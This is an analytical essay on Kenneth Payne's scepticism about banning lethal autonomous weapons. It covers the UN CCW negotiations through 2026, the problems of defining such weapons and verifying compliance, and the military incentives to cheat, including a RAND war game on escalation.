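# Kenneth Payne on regulating and banning lethal autonomous weapons

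## Payne's position and the campaign for a ban

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The UN calls them "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS, and campaigners call them "killer robots". Since 2014 governments have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Most of those states now want binding rules. Kenneth Payne, professor of strategy at King's College London, has doubted since 2017 that they will get them.

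Payne came to autonomous weapons through the psychology of strategy, the study of how minds make decisions in war. In a 2021 podcast for the Carnegie Council, an American institute for ethics in international affairs, he recalled that both his parents served in the Royal Air Force, and that he left academia near the end of his doctorate to work as a journalist and returned only around 2011. AI interested him because, for the first time, some of the minds making decisions in war might not be human. *Strategy, Evolution, and War* (2018) traces strategic thinking from apes to AI, and *I, Warbot* (2021) is about what happens when machines take over tactical decisions. He thinks autonomous weapons are dangerous but will arrive whatever agreements are signed, and he has said that he dislikes having to argue this.

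### Two weapons that already fit the definition

In *AI is coming to war, regardless of Elon Musk’s well-meaning concern*, Payne (2017) used Aegis, the air-defence system on many American warships, to show that battlefield AI had been around for years. Aegis tracks incoming aircraft and missiles by radar and identifies those that threaten the ship. In its most automatic setting, it fires interceptors without waiting for a sailor to approve each shot, but the crew watch and can stop it. Military writers call this arrangement "on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop", where a person must approve every attack.

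The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, roughly a cross between a drone and a missile. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles there, sometimes for hours, until it detects a radar signal of the right kind, then dives on the source and explodes. No one selects the particular radar or checks what is next to it.

Both systems meet the definition, but they raise different worries. Aegis protects a known ship, for minutes at a time, against objects that are nearly always weapons, while the Harpy searches for its targets. James Black of the research institute RAND Europe drew a similar contrast in evidence to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023). He said there is little room for politically explosive error when a warship shoots at a missile, but a great deal when a machine judges faces in a crowded megacity.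 A law against everything that fits the definition would cover equipment that navies have relied on for decades, so much of the diplomacy is about which systems within the definition a law should cover.

### The case for a ban

The main campaigners are Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, an international alliance it helped to found. Their deepest objection is that killing by machine violates human dignity, because the machine registers a person only as a pattern in sensor data and cannot understand what a human life is worth, and no one has weighed the decision to kill. This objection would apply even if the machine never made a mistake. Payne does not dismiss it. He told the Lords committee that the laws of war fudge a conflict between the philosophy that everybody has a right to life and the philosophy that commanders should weigh numbers of deaths, and that he saw no straightforward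 way to code that tension into a machine.

Campaigners also argue that autonomous weapons would undermine accountability. If one destroyed a bus full of civilians, the commander would not have chosen the target, the programmer would not have foreseen the attack, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. Campaigners conclude that the law of war would fail in the cases that matter most. Payne conceded much of this in the Carnegie Council interview. He thought that a tactical commander who followed the weapon's instructions was probably not responsible for what it unexpectedly did, and that the answer lay more in the liability of companies and governments. That would make someone liable for compensation, but it might not bring anyone to trial.

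The most familiar argument for a ban, and the most contested, is that it would protect civilians. Before the UN conference of November 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". The fear is that machines will misread people. Payne partly agreed in 2017. He said that machines do not tire or panic and may well shoot more accurately than soldiers, but that they were hopeless at context and could not tell whether a man reaching for a gun meant to surrender it or fire it. He compared them to Apple's Siri, which now seems a dated comparison. By 2023 he had told the Lords that GPT-4's results on tests of inferring other people's mental states had given him pause.

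Keith Dear, a former military intelligence officer then working at Fujitsu, disagreed on this point in the same Lords session. Dear proposed measuring how often soldiers make targeting errors under pressure and comparing that with the machine's error rate. If the machine makes fewer errors, he argued, withholding it would be unethical. This is a serious reply to the civilian-protection argument, though it does not address the argument from dignity. It holds only if the tests resemble a battlefield on which the enemy is trying to fool the sensors. Payne's favourite illustration of such deception is a picture of a turtle that researchers got a computer to identify, confidently, as a rifle.

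Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, adds an argument about scale. Killing a million people with rifles takes an army, because every rifle needs someone to carry it. If weapons need no operator, the number that one person can release depends only on how many that person can buy. To illustrate this, Russell helped to make the 2017 film *Slaughterbots*, in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down individuals. Dear called the film "propagandistic and overblown", arguing that defenders could jam such drones, fry their circuits or hang up nets. But Dear was answering a question about terrorists. Russell's argument applies at least as well to a state, which can afford drones that resist jamming and can choose victims who lack these defences.

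Lastly, campaigners fear an arms race in which governments buy autonomous weapons because their rivals do, until the weapons act too fast for anyone to intervene. Payne largely shares this fear. The danger he put first in 2017 was that AI might escalate a conflict, or even start one, before people could stop it. He disagrees with the campaigners about a ban because he thinks the same rivalry would wreck a treaty.

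"Ban" is a loose word for what the campaigners want. A full ban would outlaw every weapon that fits the definition, including Aegis, unless the drafters wrote in exceptions. The two-tier approach would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has backed a version that would prohibit weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately predict and weapons that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it would limit the kinds of target, the area and the duration of use, and require human supervision. Many supporters describe their aim as "meaningful human control", meaning that people must retain real judgement over the use of force, though there is no agreement on exactly what that requires. The weakest option, a non-binding code, would consist of promises about good practice that states could legally break. The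 United States sponsored a political declaration of this type in 2023.

By 2026 the two-tier approach was the serious proposal. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked states for "clear prohibitions and restrictions", which is two-tier language. This matters for judging Payne because it is much easier to predict correctly that a total ban will fail than that every binding limit will.

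### The UN talks, 2014 to 2026

The talks began as informal meetings in 2014 and moved to a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2017. In 2019 states endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. A review conference in 2021 ended without a mandate to negotiate. In 2023 states asked the expert group to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be a treaty.

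The Netherlands chaired this work from 2024 and revised a "rolling text" from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, declared the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 5 September 2026, after twelve years of talks, all 128 parties agreed on a text that includes a definition of the weapons, an outcome described in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

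In October, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Assembly resolutions are not binding, but most of the world's states supported this one. That same month, a coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, asked the coming CCW review conference for a strict mandate to negotiate for 25 days in 2027, over three sessions, and finish with a draft protocol. The Guardian reported these details, which Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) summarises.

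The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and went badly from the first day, when Russia blocked the agenda. It ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, so states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. They have until 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement" while granting that the glass might be half empty. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International saw two more years of delay. Both descriptions seem fair. The new mandate could still produce a binding protocol, but any one of the 128 parties can prevent it, and at least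 one has shown that it is willing to.

As of December 2026, Russia is the state openly blocking a mandate. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, likewise attributed its absence to Russia's refusal. The United States also resisted a timetable for binding rules and largely prefers that each state set its own controls in line with existing humanitarian law. Britain did not join the 50-state call and has long held that existing law is enough.

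China's position is less clear. At the talks in 2018, it said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them, and it defined "fully autonomous" so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. In September 2026, Lex International named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as the key opponents of negotiations, but not China.

The collapse of the Geneva talks only partly supports Payne's 2017 prediction that there would be no ban. An overwhelming majority at the conference wanted to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), again summarising the Guardian, but the consensus rule blocked them. The same rule has helped to keep the CCW from producing any new law on weapons in 30 years. Payne predicts that a treaty would fail for reasons other than voting procedure, even if states managed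 to write one, and the Geneva talks did not test that. The opposition of Russia and the United States does fit his argument, since both are among the leading developers of these weapons and want a freer hand to go on developing them.

### Payne's verdicts, 2017 to 2023

Payne first responded publicly to the campaign in August 2017, just after Elon Musk and 115 other figures from AI and robotics published an open letter to the members of the CCW. The signatories warned that time was running out and implored the members to find a way to protect the world from lethal autonomous weapons. Payne, like the press, took this as a call for a ban, and he put the chances of one at "slim to none". He agreed with the signatories that AI in war was dangerous, but wrote that battlefield AI was "almost impossible to regulate", because states would struggle to define it, inspectors would have little to look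 for, and states would gain by cheating.

"Battlefield AI" covers far more than autonomous weapons, including intelligence analysis, logistics and many other uses that no campaigner has proposed to outlaw. Payne has used this broad framing ever since, and it accounts for some of his pessimism.

In a 2018 article for the journal *Survival*, Payne expected norms to follow the technology and law to come later still. Read literally, this forecast leaves room for law eventually, and it is probably the least pessimistic thing he has written on the subject.

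Payne was most pessimistic in the 2021 interview. He began by calling an arms control agreement on AI in warfare "really difficult". A few minutes later he said that "arms control by mutual consent is not going to happen", which he described as a pessimistic conclusion he had reached after long thought. He sided with those who regard AI in combat as inevitable and want to make it as good as possible.

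In April 2023, Lord Hamilton of Epsom asked Payne and his fellow witnesses at the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee whether they had any faith in regulation. Payne called himself "a slight arms control sceptic" on AI, a phrase he said he had used at an earlier session. He said the topic made him uncomfortable because he found himself "arguing against what I want to argue".

The shift from "slim to none" to "slight" is probably a change of tone rather than a retreat. Payne gave the Lords the same reasons he had given newspaper readers six years earlier, and he conceded nothing on any of them. In the same session he dismissed a recent open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development as "wholly unrealistic" and said the pause would not happen, again because of rivalry between states. Payne is willing to change his mind in public. He told the committee that language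 models had shaken the view he had held a year earlier about how differently machines and people think, but he announced no such revision on arms control.

Payne's wording is a poor gauge of how pessimistic he was, since he moved from "really difficult" to "not going to happen" within one conversation. "Slightly sceptical" does leave more room for hope than "slim to none", so the reading that he had softened has some basis, but a witness before a parliamentary committee tends to speak more mildly than the writer of an opinion piece, which explains the difference well enough.

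Payne appears to have made no public statement about a treaty since April 2023. The September text and the failure in Geneva both came more than three years later, so his view of them is unknown.

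## Whether autonomous weapons can be defined and a ban checked

Two of Payne's objections to a treaty are practical. He doubts that states could agree on what it covered or tell whether others were complying. He also thinks they would have strong reasons to cheat, so he expects little from a ban that nobody could check.

### What a treaty would cover

Payne's argument about definition starts with the term "artificial intelligence". In the 2021 Carnegie Council interview he called it "a great marketing term" for a wide range of technologies and approaches. Armed forces use them almost everywhere. In 2023 he asked the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, "Which bit are you regulating?" His examples ranged from delivering lethal force to "sorting the pensions", which helps an army run efficiently but is not a weapon.

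Payne argued in 2021 that forbidding machines to make life-and-death decisions, rather than banning AI as such, would not solve this problem either. His example was the F-35, an American fighter whose software, some of which uses machine learning, merges intelligence from many sources into a single picture. The pilot pulls the trigger but knows only what the software has passed on about the target. Payne concluded that AI is already part of the decision, and that the drafters of a treaty could not say which part of the system they meant to forbid.

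The UN drafters have an answer to most of this. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the Group of Governmental Experts, defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no human operator intervening in those tasks. The definition does not mention AI. It excludes pension software, which includes no weapon, and the F-35, because a pilot decides to fire. It covers the Harpy, which dates from the 1980s and homes in on radar signals, regardless of whether its electronics count as intelligent.

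Payne is right, then, that nobody could ban military AI as a whole. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, agree with him that "no AI" could never work as a rule the way "no gas" has. (Paul Scharre led the Pentagon working group that drafted American policy on autonomy in weapons.) They compare such a rule to a late nineteenth-century pledge to fight without industrial technology. Yet states of that period did negotiate limits on particular industrial products, such as submarines and exploding bullets. Some of those limits failed, but not because the weapons were hard to define. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that states might agree to prohibit only the specific military uses of AI they consider especially dangerous.

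Part of Payne's objection still holds. Suppose a drone's software draws a box round a vehicle, labels it a tank and gives the operator four seconds to approve a strike. The drone is not autonomous on a literal reading, because a person has intervened, but that person has added very little. This is a more extreme case of the F-35 problem. The GGE on LAWS wrote that states should try to prevent automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's judgement uncritically, but this wording does not oblige them to do so.

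A more awkward problem surfaced on the last day of the September 2026 session. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair put on record that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers built it for. The group had considered wording based on purpose or primary function but had not adopted it. A state therefore cannot escape the rules by saying that it designed its drone for something else. But a drone's capability depends largely on its software, which its owner can change overnight. If a drone counts as capable when it has the camera, the processor and the warhead, but not yet the program that would let it attack alone, the definition may take in a large share of the armed drones now in service. If it counts only once that program is installed, a software change can move it in or out of the definition without any physical change to the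 drone.

The chair also dealt with weapons whose users narrow down the targets in advance. A weapon does not fall outside the definition just because its user chooses a class of targets and lets it pick among them, but it apparently can if the user chooses a particular formation. An order to destroy "the tanks on that road" could count as either kind of choice, depending on whether the officer who gave it had particular tanks in mind.

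In their history, Scharre and Lamberth raise a difficulty that Payne did not. They found that complete bans on a weapon have mostly held, while rules allowing it only in some circumstances have tended to collapse in wartime. Their main examples are the limits on submarine warfare and aerial bombing. The two-tier approach, which restricts area, duration and type of target, looks a lot like the rules that collapsed. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions get around this problem by announcing a total prohibition and putting the complicated exceptions into the definition of the weapon. Scharre and Lamberth also found that bans on new weapons do better when they are based on intent than on technical details, which is roughly the opposite of what the UN group decided.

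States agreed on a working definition in 2026, which Payne's remarks gave little reason to expect. The remaining problem is mostly how an outsider could tell whether a given weapon meets that definition.

### What inspectors would look for

Enriching uranium for a nuclear weapon takes large plants that inspectors can visit and satellites can photograph. Payne wrote in 2017 that AI has "no tell-tale large infrastructure", and in 2023 he told the Lords that an inspector would find "warehouses with computers and scientists". When Lord Browne pointed out that governments had brought nuclear weapons under control, Payne replied that these require rare metals, big industrial plants and centrifuges. By contrast, Italy had just banned a language model, and people there could get round the ban with just a VPN, a cheap service that disguises an internet user's location.

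The technology is also dual-use. Payne pointed out in 2021 that an algorithm that spots a tank in a forest can be retrained to spot a tumour on a mammogram. An inspector who found the algorithm would therefore learn little about how its owner intended to use it.

The comparison with uranium is fair for software, but a drone also has physical parts, such as wings or rotors and something to carry the explosive. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) reports that about 40 countries have armed drones. A treaty that abolished them all would be fairly easy to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays and for mounting points under the wings. Altmann, a retired physicist who has worked on disarmament since 1985, thinks this would be the best solution but that it comes too late, because the countries that own armed drones will not give them up. Scharre and Lamberth suggest a narrower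 ban on all small armed drones, whether or not they are autonomous. Several Cold War treaties set a good precedent by eliminating or limiting whole classes of missile, including conventional ones, because observers could count missiles much more easily than they could tell which carried nuclear warheads. Verification is therefore possible if states will ban more than the weapons that worry them, but it is hard to see them agreeing to that after a decade in which small drones have become ordinary military equipment.

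A ban on autonomy that let states keep their drones would face Payne's best argument. He said in 2021 that a state is "only ever potentially one upload away" from turning a system under human control into an autonomous one, and nobody watching could easily tell. His opponents concede this. Altmann calls it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack by itself. Scharre and Lamberth call inspections a weak solution because a state could update its software after the inspectors left, far faster than it could build missiles. They hope that continuous monitoring of the software, or hardware with the permitted functions built in, might one day solve the problem.

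### Libya and the Harpy

Payne told the Lords that third parties find it "really hard to know what the code is permitting". He gave the example of a report a couple of years earlier that an autonomous drone had killed somebody for the first time, in Libya. He said people had argued ever since about whether the drone was fully autonomous, what sort it was and who was using it.

The source was a 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, and the panel claimed less than the headlines did. It described the 2020 retreat of troops loyal to Khalifa Haftar, a commander who had tried to take Tripoli. The panel wrote that remotely piloted drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons systems had "hunted down and remotely engaged" the troops and their supply convoys. As an example of the autonomous systems, it named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target. The panel said these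 systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

That sentence is about how the weapons had been set up. The panel did not state in the passage that a Kargu-2 had killed a person, or that one had picked its own target on a particular occasion. The panel wrote of "significant casualties" in the next paragraph, but it was referring to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's case study for the Red Cross's online casebook, includes an article from The Verge that applied the phrase to Haftar's forces in general. The article was otherwise careful, and noted that the panel had not said outright that autonomous machines killed anyone.

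Later testimony did not settle the matter. STM, the manufacturer, had advertised the Kargu-2 as carrying machine-learning algorithms that worked against vehicles and people. It then denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Unnamed Turkish military sources, quoted in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021), said the drones had flown themselves to the target area and operators on the ground then decided whether to strike. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says a contractor's boasts about AI are often no more credible than a bad actor's assurance that a human is always in the loop. It adds that even taking such a weapon apart will not always reveal what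 it can do.

The Libyan case is therefore poor evidence that a machine chose to kill someone in 2020. It does support Payne's point, because a UN panel with confidential military sources could identify the model of drone but could not show the public who or what had selected the targets.

The Harpy supports his argument less well. When Lord Fairfax asked whether it was in a legal grey area, Payne agreed that it was a grey area, but he meant that it was unclear how much the Harpy could do without a person. Yet how the Harpy works is publicly known, and its manufacturer has advertised it as "an autonomous weapon". People disagree about what to call it. Jack McDonald, a colleague of Payne's at King's College London, told The Verge that some experts class loitering munitions as lethal autonomous weapons and others do not, partly because the line between "automated" and "autonomous" has moved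 over the decades. The Harpy would count as an autonomous weapon under the UN definition, since it picks its own target from a class. Whether a particular Harpy attack was lawful is a separate question, which depends on where its users sent it and what else was there.

### Altmann's secure records

Even if nobody can check a drone before it attacks, inspectors might be able to check it afterwards. In 2013, Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed a treaty that would require a responsible person to control every attack by an uncrewed weapon, with exceptions for close-in defences such as the Phalanx guns on warships. States would have to keep proof of that control.

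Suppose an operator orders a drone to fire a missile. A "black box" in the control station records the video and data on the operator's screen, the operator's hands on the controls (on film), the commands, and the names of the operator and the commander responsible. The recording runs from just before the target is selected until shortly after the order to attack. A separate black box on the drone records the launch and its exact time. The attacking state keeps both sets of data.

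Computers then run each record through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short code. Changing a single bit of the file would produce a different code. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the file, so the codes would be useless to an enemy who stole them. The codes, with their times, go into "glass boxes" that inspectors may read. Immediately after the attack, the control station also sends its code to the drone, which stores it. The station's time must be earlier than the drone's, and the station's code on the drone is evidence that the two were in contact. An international organisation collects the codes on periodic visits or over a secure connection.

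Months later, when the details no longer matter to the fighting, the organisation chooses some attacks, at random or because something looked suspicious, and asks for the full records. It runs the same function on them. If the new codes match the old ones, the state has handed over what it originally recorded.

The method is cheap, since armed forces already routinely record remote attacks, and it does not require anyone to show foreigners their source code. The second advantage matters because Turkey, where STM makes the Kargu-2, insisted at the September 2026 session that nothing in the group's report should oblige states to share source code or training data. But governments would still have to admit inspectors and hand over combat footage, and they have not come close to agreeing to either. Under the 2025 draft, states would review their own weapons and investigate their own incidents.

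Tampering is a more serious difficulty than Altmann's title suggests. A matching code proves that nobody changed the record after the computer made the code, but not that the record was accurate to begin with. A state could film an officer pressing a button that did nothing, or leave the boxes off some of its drones. Altmann suggests looking for reactions too quick for a human, swarms that split into more groups than anyone could have had operators for, and witnesses and footage online. He accepts that researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

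The proof also comes late. Altmann would allow a delay of months, though not much more than a year. Evidence on that timetable might deter a government that cares about its reputation or fears prosecution, but it would do less to deter one that expected to have won the war by then.

### One munition, before and after an update

A loitering munition with a camera, a radio link and an explosive charge might circle over an area until it finds something that looks like a tank, then send the picture to its operator and dive only if the operator approves. Its owner could later install an update that lets it dive without waiting for approval.

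An inspector who examined the hardware would find the same munition on both days. The inspector could tell from the camera and processor that it could recognise targets, and from the radio that a person could control it, but not whether a person had to. Hardware would settle the matter only in unusual cases, such as a munition with no radio, which could not receive a person's approval to strike.

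Inspecting the code would reveal more, but only about the program installed that day. Before the update, a competent inspector with full access could probably find the step at which the program waits for approval. The inspector might also find an autonomous mode already written but switched off, as the Kargu-2 reportedly has both manual and autonomous modes. The update would remove the approval step, but the owner chooses when to install it and would be unlikely to do so just before a visit. Inspectors could keep a hash of the approved program and compare it with the program on the munition at the next visit, but the owner could reinstall the approved version first.

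Of the three, only the attack records could expose the update in use. An approved strike leaves a film of the operator and a command timed before the dive. An autonomous strike leaves no command, so its owner has to hide the attack or forge the record. Forgery is easiest with loitering munitions, because Altmann's cross-check relies on two boxes in two places and a loitering munition destroys its own box when it explodes. He proposes that the munition send its data just before the attack to the control station, where a computer would produce both codes. Everything the inspectors later receive would then come from one building under the owner's control. And if the enemy jammed the radio, an honest user's records might have the same gaps as a cheat's. Altmann says that rules for such weapons still need working out.

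None of this would catch a state that updated ten thousand munitions and kept them in a warehouse, because there would be no attacks to examine.

### Treaties with little verification

Supporters of a ban can reply that other weapons treaties work without inspectors. Scharre and Lamberth list several that have no formal verification, including the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, the 1925 protocol against poison gas and the CCW itself. They argue that states mainly need some way to see what their rivals are doing, and that their own satellites and spies may be enough. They also argue that fear of retaliation in kind does more than the law to make states comply.

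The ban on blinding lasers, which states added to the CCW in 1995, is the campaigners' favourite precedent. It outlawed a weapon before any army had come to depend on it, and Scharre and Lamberth judge that it has worked remarkably well. They attribute this to its narrow scope. It still permits "dazzlers", lasers that blind people temporarily, so armies gave up very little. An autonomous weapon has no such harmless substitute if its owner wants to strike faster than a human can approve, or when the enemy has jammed the radio. Breaches of the laser ban would also be easier to detect, because a doctor can find laser burns on a soldier's retinas, whereas a destroyed tank looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target.

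The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a closer match. Biology is dual-use, a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory, and the treaty has no inspectorate. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. Most states still appear to have kept the treaty, and Scharre and Lamberth count the ban among the most successful, though they note some violators. The worst was the Soviet Union, which helped write the treaty and then ran a huge secret programme in breach of it, as Boris Yeltsin admitted only in 1992.

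Both sides can use that history. Payne fears that a state could cheat for years without being caught, and this has already happened once under a treaty with the same weakness. Yet few people would call the convention a mistake, because it made governments hide and deny any germ weapons they had, and kept them from openly parading or exporting them. A treaty on autonomous weapons might achieve as much, but that would be less comfort to a general facing an enemy who had kept the software in reserve. Whether states would accept that risk depends on how large an advantage they think the software would give.

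## Whether military competition would break a ban

In 2023 Payne told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that states would have "a huge incentive to cheat" on any regulation if they believed that AI conferred a profound military advantage. He thinks the advantage would be very large, and he made most of his case for this in an article five years earlier.

### From speed to cheating

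Payne's argument in *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) starts from the speed and accuracy of machines. An AI system had already beaten an experienced pilot in simulated air combat, and he expected machines to manoeuvre faster and shoot more precisely than people. Other things being equal, he wrote, "marginal quality might prove totally decisive". When two such machines meet, the slightly better one may win nearly every time because it shoots first.

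On Payne's argument, a second-rate combat algorithm may be worth very little. This differs from nuclear weapons, which are worth having even if they are crude. North Korea's arsenal is crude compared with America's, but it still deters because even a few bombs getting through would be intolerable.

States also can't be sure who is ahead. They can count missile silos by satellite, but they can judge the quality of an algorithm only when someone uses it. Payne compared this uncertainty with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Americans suspected that the Soviet Union had overtaken them. He also expected AI to favour the attacker, who chooses when to strike, so a state that underestimated a rival might have no time to catch up.

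Military competition creates a security dilemma, in which one state arms because it fears what its rival may have, the rival sees this and arms too, and both end up less safe. A treaty would not remove the fear because cheating would be hard to detect, so each government would still have to consider what would happen if it were the only one complying.

In the 2021 Carnegie Council interview, Payne added that some societies might be "cavalier" about letting machines make decisions in war. Others would have to compete with them, which could "drag you to be more permissive than you would otherwise like". He told the Lords that the public would probably hold machines to a higher standard than soldiers in sparing civilians. But he suspected that the security dilemma would lead to looser standards for weapons than for driverless cars.

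Much of this depends on the claim that a small lead decides battles, and the evidence for that is thin. In a simulated dogfight, the two sides start equal and only their decisions differ. Real armies also differ in numbers, ammunition and geography, and they jam each other's equipment. Payne himself said in 2021 that the board game Go, where AI also won a famous victory, "strips away much of the messy complexity of reality". In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) sees a great deal of hype, especially among technologists, about military AI transforming deterrence.

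Payne's broad framing matters here too, because a state that gave up autonomous weapons could still use AI to find targets, plan routes and aim. If it cheated, it would gain only the advantage of taking the person out of the decision, which might be large in a dogfight but negligible in an attack on a bridge.

### The temptation in numbers

The following numbers are illustrative and come from neither Payne nor his critics. Suppose that keeping the treaty is worth 3 to a state, cheating undetected is worth 5, and cheating and getting caught is worth 1. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, cheating is worth on average 5(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 5 − 4*p*. Cheating is therefore worth more than keeping the treaty when the chance of getting caught is below one half.

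If the military prize rises from 5 to 10, cheating is worth 10 − 9*p*, which makes it the better choice unless the chance of getting caught exceeds seven ninths, or about 78%. The threshold rises even though the inspectors are no worse than before. With a prize of 100, they would have to catch 98% of cheats. Payne's claim about decisive advantage therefore matters a great deal to his case, because a bigger prize requires better verification, and he thinks verification would be poor.

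Heavier penalties could partly offset this. If the payoff for getting caught were −4 instead of 1, an even chance of detection would again be enough to deter cheating for a prize of 10. But it is hard to say who would impose such a penalty on Russia or the United States.

The example leaves out the fear of being the only one to comply. Suppose that keeping the treaty is worth nothing if the rival is secretly cheating, and that a government puts the chance of this at one in three. Keeping the treaty is then worth 2 on average. Even with the original prize of 5, the chance of getting caught would have to exceed three quarters to deter cheating. (This assumes that cheating is worth as much as before, though it would probably be worth less if both sides did it.) Suspicion alone produces this result, even if the rival is complying.

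The example also leaves out things that would help the treaty hold. In the example a state chooses once, but real states deal with each other for decades. A state caught cheating could lose years of benefit from the treaty and find it harder to get agreement on trade or nuclear weapons. It might also lose allies who care about its reputation. The prospect of these losses would do little to deter a government that thinks it is about to fight for its survival, but most of the time, most governments do not think that.

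### The argument over "arms race"

Payne calls the present competition an arms race, but Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, disagrees. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He then applied a test from Michael Wallace's 1979 work, in which military spending normally grows by 4 or 5% a year, but by more than 10%, and sometimes as much as 25%, in an arms race. An outside estimate put American military research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. Scharre repeated this argument in Carnegie Council's *AI & Warfare* (2024), by which time the share had reached about 1%.

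Payne told the Lords that he saw the logic of the comparison with electricity, but that it did not rule out an arms race in autonomous weapons. He suspected that some people avoided the term "arms race" for fear of making the rivalry worse. His argument about the comparison is stronger, since an autonomous weapon is plainly a weapon, whatever else its software could do. Scharre is right that the spending he cites does not look like an arms race. But spending is a poor measure of autonomy, because an update that let an existing drone work without an operator would barely show up in a budget.

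Scharre rejects Payne's label, but the disagreement makes little difference to the prospects for a treaty, because he accepts that there is a security dilemma. He worries most about speed. If one side's machines react faster than people can, the other side has to automate to keep up, until neither controls the pace of the fighting. He compares this with stock markets, where high-speed trading programs have contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too quickly, but nobody has the authority to impose such a pause on two warring states. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre called the rivalry between America and China an "adoption competition" and said that a total ban on autonomous weapons was unrealistic given the military incentives, which is largely Payne's view too.

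Payne is also wary of how Westerners talk about the race. "We kind of project our fears on to China a little bit", he told the Lords. China evidently feels it is the one lagging in science and technology, and the invasion of Ukraine showed that Russia's army was weaker than many had feared. He warned against demonising the other side.

The warning suggests that the dilemma is less fixed than Payne sometimes makes it sound. If governments overrate their rivals, some of the pressure to cheat comes from bad information, and better information might reduce that pressure. Payne did not draw this conclusion, and exaggerated fears can drive an arms race just as accurate ones can.

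### The RAND war game

Payne's main evidence for how this competition might go wrong is a war game that RAND described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, explained the set-up in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). In the scenario, China was the dominant power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all four had AI and autonomous systems. Wong's team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed. As far as Payne knew, the game involved no computers, only people round a table imagining that they and their enemies had such machines.

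The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, published a move-by-move account of the game. The Americans began with a cyberattack that did little damage to a Chinese aircraft carrier. Later China, on the advice of its AI, sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could see no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot down some uncrewed ones. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine.

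These were the first deaths, and Wong recalled that it was "a different game after that". China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which took casualties and withdrew. China then declared victory. The Americans said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if play had continued.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. Payne recalled instead that each side had felt it had to strike first because it assumed the other's systems were more autonomous and more likely to escalate. He qualified this with "if I remember rightly", and RAND does not list his explanation among its insights. In the Sasakawa account, the escalation resulted more from the Americans' confusion over what China's AI was trying to do and from the players' willingness to attack machines when no lives were at stake.

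The game fits Payne's point about scruples better. The Americans and Japanese left more decisions to people, which made them less likely to escalate but also left them reacting to China, the disadvantage Payne expects cautious states to face.

Still, this was one tabletop exercise, and different players might have stopped at the blockade. RAND called its study exploratory and recommended further games. The players were also responding to a crisis, not deciding whether to keep a treaty.

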